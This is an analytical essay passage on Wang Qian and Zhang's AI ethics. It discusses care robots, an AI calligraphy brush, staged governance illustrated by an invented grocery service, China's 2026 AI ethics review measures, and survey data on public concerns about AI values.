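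Human abilities also matter for what people do for one another. Wang and Zhang accept companion and teaching robots for children, provided the robots do not reduce children's contact with adults or make children dependent on the machines. They apply a similar condition to care robots for old people. On sex robots, they warn against treating women's bodies as objects and commodities.

Wang and Zhang cite publications for each of these warnings, but the publications don't establish the harms. For children, they cite Neil Selwyn's 2019 book on whether robots should replace teachers. For old people, they cite a 2015 article by Jenkins and Draper on the views of older people and their carers. Such views matter a great deal in deciding what care should be like, but they can't show whether people in homes with robots get fewer visitors.

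The effect probably depends on what happens to the time carers save. Suppose a carer visits an old man for an hour, spending 40 minutes lifting and washing him and 20 talking to him. If a robot does the lifting and washing, the carer can talk to him for the whole hour. But the care company could also cut the visit to 20 minutes and keep the savings, or cancel it and leave him with only a talking robot.

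Wang's philosophy of organism is useful here because it directs attention to these relations rather than to the robot alone. *机体主义视角的技术哲学探析* ("An organicist inquiry into the philosophy of technology"), a 2012 paper by Wang's Dalian colleague Yu Xue, connects organicist thinking with actor-network theory, cyborgs and the ethics of responsibility. Actor-network theory treats people and things as parts of networks in which both affect what happens, and a cyborg combines a living body and a machine. Wang has written on several of these subjects with co-authors. Dalian University of Technology lists a 2019 article with Chen Jia on actor-network theory and two 2021 publications, an article with Tang Yueming on the social risks of human enhancement and a three-page piece with Yu on human–machine relations.

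This approach assesses a care robot together with the old man it looks after, his family and his carers. A robot can pass every safety test and still damage the whole they form if the man's children stop visiting. The comparison with an organism is limited because the man, unlike a liver, has interests separate from those of the whole, and a smoothly running care home may still make him miserable.

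Robots that look or sound human also raise the question of which human feelings robots cannot or should not replace. Wang and Zhang leave this question open, but note that machines will express emotion more and more realistically. Research on human-like machines continues at Dalian, where Yu and Jin (2024) examine the arguments for them in *The Three Approaches of Justification Towards Anthropomorphism in Machines*. The instrumentalist argument defends human features as a means to an end. By Wang's standard, getting a child to use a robot more would not be enough to justify giving it a friendly face, since the child might then spend less time with her parents.

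The doctor is a harder case because Wang and Zhang don't separate the two claims. They think that doctors need AI to help with diagnosis, but must also judge the illness as a whole and communicate with the patient emotionally. Without that communication, they say, accurate diagnosis and prompt treatment are difficult. They offer no study to support this. One patient might admit to drinking only to a doctor he trusted, but another might find it easier to tell a machine. If AI diagnosed better in both cases, the argument from accuracy would fail. A patient with a fatal illness might still want to hear about it from another person, which is a reason to keep a doctor involved.

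### The AI writing brush

Wang and Zhang use an example from the American philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham, who remarked after observing Chinese calligraphy that a child practising with a brush can feel as if he is holding his ancestors' hands. They ask whose hand the child would be holding if someone gave him an AI brush that writes beautiful characters by itself. They say the new brush would save effort and sell well, but the child would lose the practice that cultivates body and mind, and a skill passed on since about the Warring States period would stop with him.

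The remark is unsourced, but it fits Carl Mitcham's published views. His *Varieties of Technological Experience* (2018), a review of Yuk Hui's book on technology in China, describes Chinese writing as a form of self-cultivation. The brush example is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence about what children learn. But it identifies the child's practice as something a perfect sheet of calligraphy can't replace, because the practice is part of the point.

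In 2019 *People's Daily* showed a calligraphy robot and described it as a way to preserve the culture of writing characters. Language Log's *Robot calligraphy* replied that the robot did not match human calligraphy or preserve it. Wang would surely agree, since a robot can write characters without teaching any child to use a brush.

ColloGraphy, a project at the MIT Media Lab, instead lets the learner feel another writer's movements. The learner holds a brush that moves the hand in three dimensions while characters appear. The project's designer hopes this will help people learn stroke order faster, but that is still a hypothesis. Mitcham asked whose hand the child is holding, and with this device it is almost literally the other writer's. By Wang's reasoning, a school could refuse the brush that writes for the child and still try this one, provided that the child eventually learns to write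 without it.

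## How Wang's technology ethics is put into practice

A school can choose between two brushes in a staff meeting, but decisions about AI usually involve companies that profit from a product, officials who have to approve it and users who cannot see how it works. Applying Wang's principles therefore requires people to do it and a procedure to follow, and the 2026 article outlines both.

### Self-discipline and external discipline

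Wang and Zhang want self-discipline (自律), which is control by a person's own conscience and habits, to work together with external discipline (他律), which comes from rules, reviewers and regulators. They cite Wang's *General Theory of Technology Ethics* (2011) on this point.

For AI, external discipline needs representatives of the affected groups who can recognise ethical and legal problems and work through an institution that enforces the rules. Wang and Zhang admit that the public often cannot supervise a system once it becomes too specialised or opaque for outsiders to follow. This is one reason the engineers' own conscience matters so much. An engineer determined to profit improperly from an AI system may keep finding ways past review, however many layers it has.

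Users need self-discipline too. When teenagers cannot stop using AI, schools and parents often cut off the internet or forcibly keep them away from AI. Wang and Zhang think this rarely cures the dependence, and would rather teach teenagers to treat AI as a tool.

That asks a lot of a 14-year-old when the company may employ a team to keep her using its app, and of an engineer whose employer can fire her for refusing to build something. Relying on conscience works much better when the rules protect people who act on it.

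### Assessment before development

Wang and Zhu (2008), in *The Ethical Perspective of the Evaluation of Technical Result*, explain that modern technologies have become so complex and interconnected that their effects are hard to determine, so people need to understand, evaluate and reflect on them to avoid harm. Wang and Zhu think ethical evaluation has its own role in this, but also its own difficulties, which affect the whole evaluation.

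The 2026 article divides the work into three stages: assessment before development, adjustable governance during use, and periodic reflection. In the assessment, engineers and ethicists work with managers, officials and the public to decide which lines of AI development should continue and which should stop. They base the decision on how well human abilities and the uses of AI fit each other.

The danger is that they will guess wrong. A company can change a design cheaply early on, when it knows little about the effects. It knows much more once millions of people use the product, but by then it can change much less.

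Wang and Zhang recommend responsible innovation, which considers risk early, as a model for this stage. *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* (Wang Shuo, 2026) traces the European version, "responsible research and innovation", to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. The European version covers public engagement, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. Wang Qian has also studied responsible innovation in Dalian's high-tech park, in a 2015 paper with Yu Jing and Liu Shengbo that Dalian University of Technology lists among his publications.

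The moral standard for the assessment is the alignment of virtue and happiness (德福一致). Chinese philosophers also use this phrase for the question of whether good people end up happy. Wang and Zhang use it to mean that people may pursue the benefits of a technology, but not by immoral means. An AI system that makes a few people better off by harming others violates the principle, even if those who gain don't know they are hurting anyone.

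A technology that helps most people but harms a few is harder to judge. A banking app, for example, might please nine customers in ten but shut out the tenth. Wang and Zhang's example does not cover this case, but they also want AI to benefit everyone it affects, particularly people who cannot keep up with it. By that standard, the bank would at least have to give the tenth customer another way to get to her money.

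### Warning signs in an invented service

Most existing codes and rules, Wang and Zhang complain, respond to harms that AI has already caused. They suggest looking for early signs that a supplier has bad intentions:

- The company gains a lot from a new service, but users do not find it more convenient, safer or more effective. They have to keep handing over personal information and promising not to hold the company responsible.
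- The service manipulates, misleads or pressures users into buying things, while the supplier refuses responsibility and blames any problems on the uncertainty of the technology.

Basket is an invented service that uses AI to order groceries for old people. At first the company asks only for an address and a list of favourite foods. After three months it demands access to customers' bank statements, and after six it makes customers give up any claim for wrong orders, though the deliveries have not improved. It also adds its own brand of vitamins to every order unless the customer removes them. When the vitamins react badly with a customer's medicine, the company says that nobody can predict what an AI will do.

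Basket shows both signs, but a reviewer should still check the company's excuses. A request for data can be legitimate. A service that looked for dangerous combinations of vitamins and medicines, for example, would need to know a customer's prescriptions. The reviewer could have Basket stop reading the bank statements of 1,000 customers for a month. If their orders were just as good, the service would not need the statements.

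She could test the steering in a similar way. If 30% of customers buy the vitamins when Basket adds them automatically, but only 5% choose them from a plain list, the automatic setting accounts for most of the sales.

The excuse about uncertainty is also weak. If one order in 10,000 contains a dangerous combination and Basket delivers 500,000 orders a week, about 50 orders a week will be dangerous. The company can predict that there will be some without knowing which ones, and it could hire a pharmacist.

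Most of this evidence appears only after launch, which is late for an early warning. A reviewer could find some of it sooner by reading the draft terms of service and checking the default settings. The signs are also much more useful for identifying greedy companies than harmful products. For example, an honest company whose product slowly made people forget how to cook would show neither sign.

### Governance during use

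After launch, ethics committees and regulators supervise risky or controversial projects and decide whether to change how companies develop an AI system or how people use it. Journalists and the public can also criticise these projects. Wang and Zhang hope that AI will then replace human abilities in gradual, orderly steps. They presumably don't mean all abilities, since they want to protect some from replacement altogether. The main risk is that a company will change its product faster than anyone can review it.

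Designers can put some of this ethics into practice through "moralizing technology" (道德物化), building moral aims into a device. Wang and Zhang's example is a screen that makes teenagers take timed breaks. The idea comes from Dutch philosophers of technology. In *Insights from Moralizing Technology on the Ethics of Contemporary Science and Technology*, Wang Xiaowei (2023) defends it against the charge that it takes away people's status as agents. He adds that citizens need enough technical knowledge to take part in design decisions.

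The timed screen is hard to reconcile with Wang and Zhang's view of teenagers, because it is a milder form of the disconnection that they say rarely works. They might answer that good conduct starts with action, which becomes a habit and gradually forms a conscience. A school could test this by switching off the timer after three months and seeing whether pupils still take breaks.

In his work on education, Wang describes moral development in a different order. In *From Experience to Understanding*, Wang and Yu (2024) want students to move from ethical knowledge to moral feeling, then to moral will and finally to moral action. They think current teaching connects these steps poorly. Their remedies include simulations, site visits, role play and rehearsing decisions. They class such methods as *ji*, or skill, and want students to go on to grasp the *dao* of technology ethics and apply it at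 work.

For some time, Wang has wanted engineering ethics teaching to be practical. In *Directing engineering ethics training toward practical effectiveness* (2015), he responds to the complaint that engineering ethics focuses too narrowly on professional conduct, and proposes training through interpretation, operation and dialogue. *Engineering Ethics*, Wang's textbook with Li Zhengfeng, Cong Hangqing and others, teaches through cases but keeps professional ethics at its centre. A convincing test of either approach would have to follow graduates into their jobs, since a student can object to an unsafe product in a class role-play and still keep quiet when a real manager wants to release one.

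Governance also has to help people whom new technology leaves behind. Wang and Zhang reject the view that progress makes these people's difficulties unavoidable. They propose "green channels", special routes suited to people's circumstances, and clearer voice and text instructions. They mention banking, transport, medicine and epidemic monitoring, the last presumably because people in China had to show health codes on their phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also want designers to study the difficulties and accidents that old people, small children and unskilled users might have with a product.

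These proposals rely heavily on better technology. Clearer instructions would help a customer who finds a bank's app confusing, but one without a smartphone needs a staffed counter.

### Periodic reflection

The last stage involves everyone who makes or uses AI. Wang and Zhang want people to keep a "psychological distance" from it by remembering that it is a tool and, when necessary, finding other ways to live and work. This distance lets people consider whether to change course. Wang and Zhang hope the practice will become a general culture.

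They set no dates for this reflection and assign nobody to organise it, so it could easily never happen. Keeping one's distance from AI also requires alternatives. An office worker can decide to write her own letters for a month, but a customer cannot keep her distance from a bank's AI after the bank has closed all its branches. The green channels would help here too by keeping some of those alternatives open.

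### China's ethics review rules

China already has rules that do some of what Wang and Zhang propose. The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) took effect on 20 March 2026, the day they were issued, and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April. Anyone who breaks them can face penalties under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a trial guideline from ten government departments.

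The authorities are still working out how to apply them. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that a pilot would begin in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft into English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, so readers should be careful with that version.

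The measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or the environment. Organisations doing this work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If they have no suitable committee, they must use an outside service centre. An ordinary review requires a meeting of at least five members, who normally have 30 days to approve the project, return it for revision and another review, or reject it. They then check approved projects, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

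Some projects also need a second review by government-organised experts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), these include systems that affect public opinion or psychological behaviour and systems that make highly automated decisions. These projects are normally checked at least every six months. A project may skip the second review if another approval or filing procedure already covers its ethics.

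This system fits the first two of Wang and Zhang's stages fairly well. The committee's membership resembles their partnership of engineers and ethicists, though the required experts do not include users or workers. The measures also require channels for reporting violations, which could help an engineer whose conscience conflicts with her employer's orders.

The committees consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Basket would probably have trouble meeting several of these. A committee is less likely to ask whether a product weakens people's abilities or ends a craft, though it could under well-being. Committees also review one project at a time, so none would have to consider the combined effect of fifty apps that each take over a small, harmless part of people's work.

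Wang and Zhang revised their article in June 2026, after the measures took effect, but do not discuss the measures. They point out that no single body rules on "value alignment", or whether AI conforms to human values, which is still true under the measures. They think the many different interpretations of value alignment create hidden obstacles to fairness.

The measures leave most decisions to many separate committees, so two companies could get opposite decisions about nearly identical products. Each company also pays for the committee that judges its work. The measures require organisations to protect their committees' independence, but a member may still find it hard to reject the product her employer most wants to sell. A single national body would be more consistent and more independent of any one company, but it would impose its own view of human values on everyone.

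### What a reviewer would have to add

Wang and Zhang do not give a scoring rule or a threshold for stopping a project, and neither do the measures. A reviewer has to supply one, and can use the alignment of virtue and happiness as a guide.

Suppose she gives Basket 9 out of 10 for convenience, 8 for price and 1 for safety. The average is 6, so Basket would pass with a pass mark of 5. But if benefits cannot excuse crossing a moral line, a high score for price should not make up for a very low one for safety. A better rule would set a minimum for each moral requirement and weigh the benefits only if the product met them all. With a minimum of 4 for safety, Basket fails. This rule is a reconstruction, and choosing 4 instead of 2 is a moral judgement.

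The reviewer would also need to turn the scores into something she can check. She might decide before launch to suspend the automatic vitamins if more than one order in 100,000 contains a dangerous combination. At 500,000 orders a week, that still allows five dangerous orders a week, which she may well think is too many. She would then have to decide when to look at the figures again, who has the final say if the committee splits, and who collects the figures, preferably someone outside the company.

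### What research can measure

Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, thinks this lack of practical detail is common in the field. By his count, Chinese core journals had published 7,103 papers on the ethics of science and technology by 2024, about 60% of them since 2019. Most research in the field remains normative, meaning it argues about what people should do, and he thinks it guides governance poorly. He points out that organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, but that these led to few concrete measures. He recommends surveys, case studies, simulations and analysis of social media.

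Wang Shuo does not name Wang Qian, but the criticism applies to much of the 2026 article, which asks people to watch for bad effects without telling them what to measure. Empirical work could also correct some of the article's assumptions, such as Wang and Zhang's expectation that the public will lean towards virtue. Wang Shuo describes an analysis of online reactions to He Jiankui, the scientist who produced gene-edited babies in 2018. Officials and elites condemned He, but some members of the public thought it more important for China to get ahead in technology than to follow international ethics. Adding members of the public to a committee might therefore not strengthen its defence of virtue.

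Surveys can show what people worry about, though they need careful interpretation. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, collected 1,052 valid responses online in 2023. Participants rated nine values, and the average ratings were all between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5. The researchers then used a statistical model to see how strongly each rating was linked to a person's overall sensitivity to the values at stake in AI. They measured this sensitivity by how widespread, important and lasting people thought these values were. Seven values had a significant link, in this order:

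1. transparency
2. fairness of algorithms
3. job security
4. responsibility for harm
5. human agency
6. emotional balance
7. agreement between AI's choices and human values

Information security and environmental protection had no significant link with sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither had attracted wide public concern, and suggest that better laws and data protection may explain the result for security. Their model does not show that public concern was limited. If nearly everyone worried about security to the same degree, the link could be weak even if people cared a great deal, because that worry would not help to distinguish more sensitive people from less sensitive ones.

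The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers relied largely on methods such as convenience sampling, which uses whoever is easy to reach, and snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. The survey was also online, so it missed many of the people Wang and Zhang's green channels are meant to help. These methods cannot establish that the ranking holds for China as a whole, although the researchers consider their sample representative. People may well have changed their minds about AI since 2023, too.

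The results are still useful for planning a review. Transparency ranks first, which supports Wang and Zhang's concern about black boxes. People under 18 and over 55 were more sensitive than those in between, so a reviewer should hear from both groups. Human agency, which is more central to Wang's own thought, ranks only fifth. This does not show that Wang is wrong to emphasise it, just as the weak result for the environment does not justify leaving nature out of great dao. Even a perfect survey of Basket's customers could show only how many would accept the risk from the vitamins, and the few who took the wrong medicine would still need protection.
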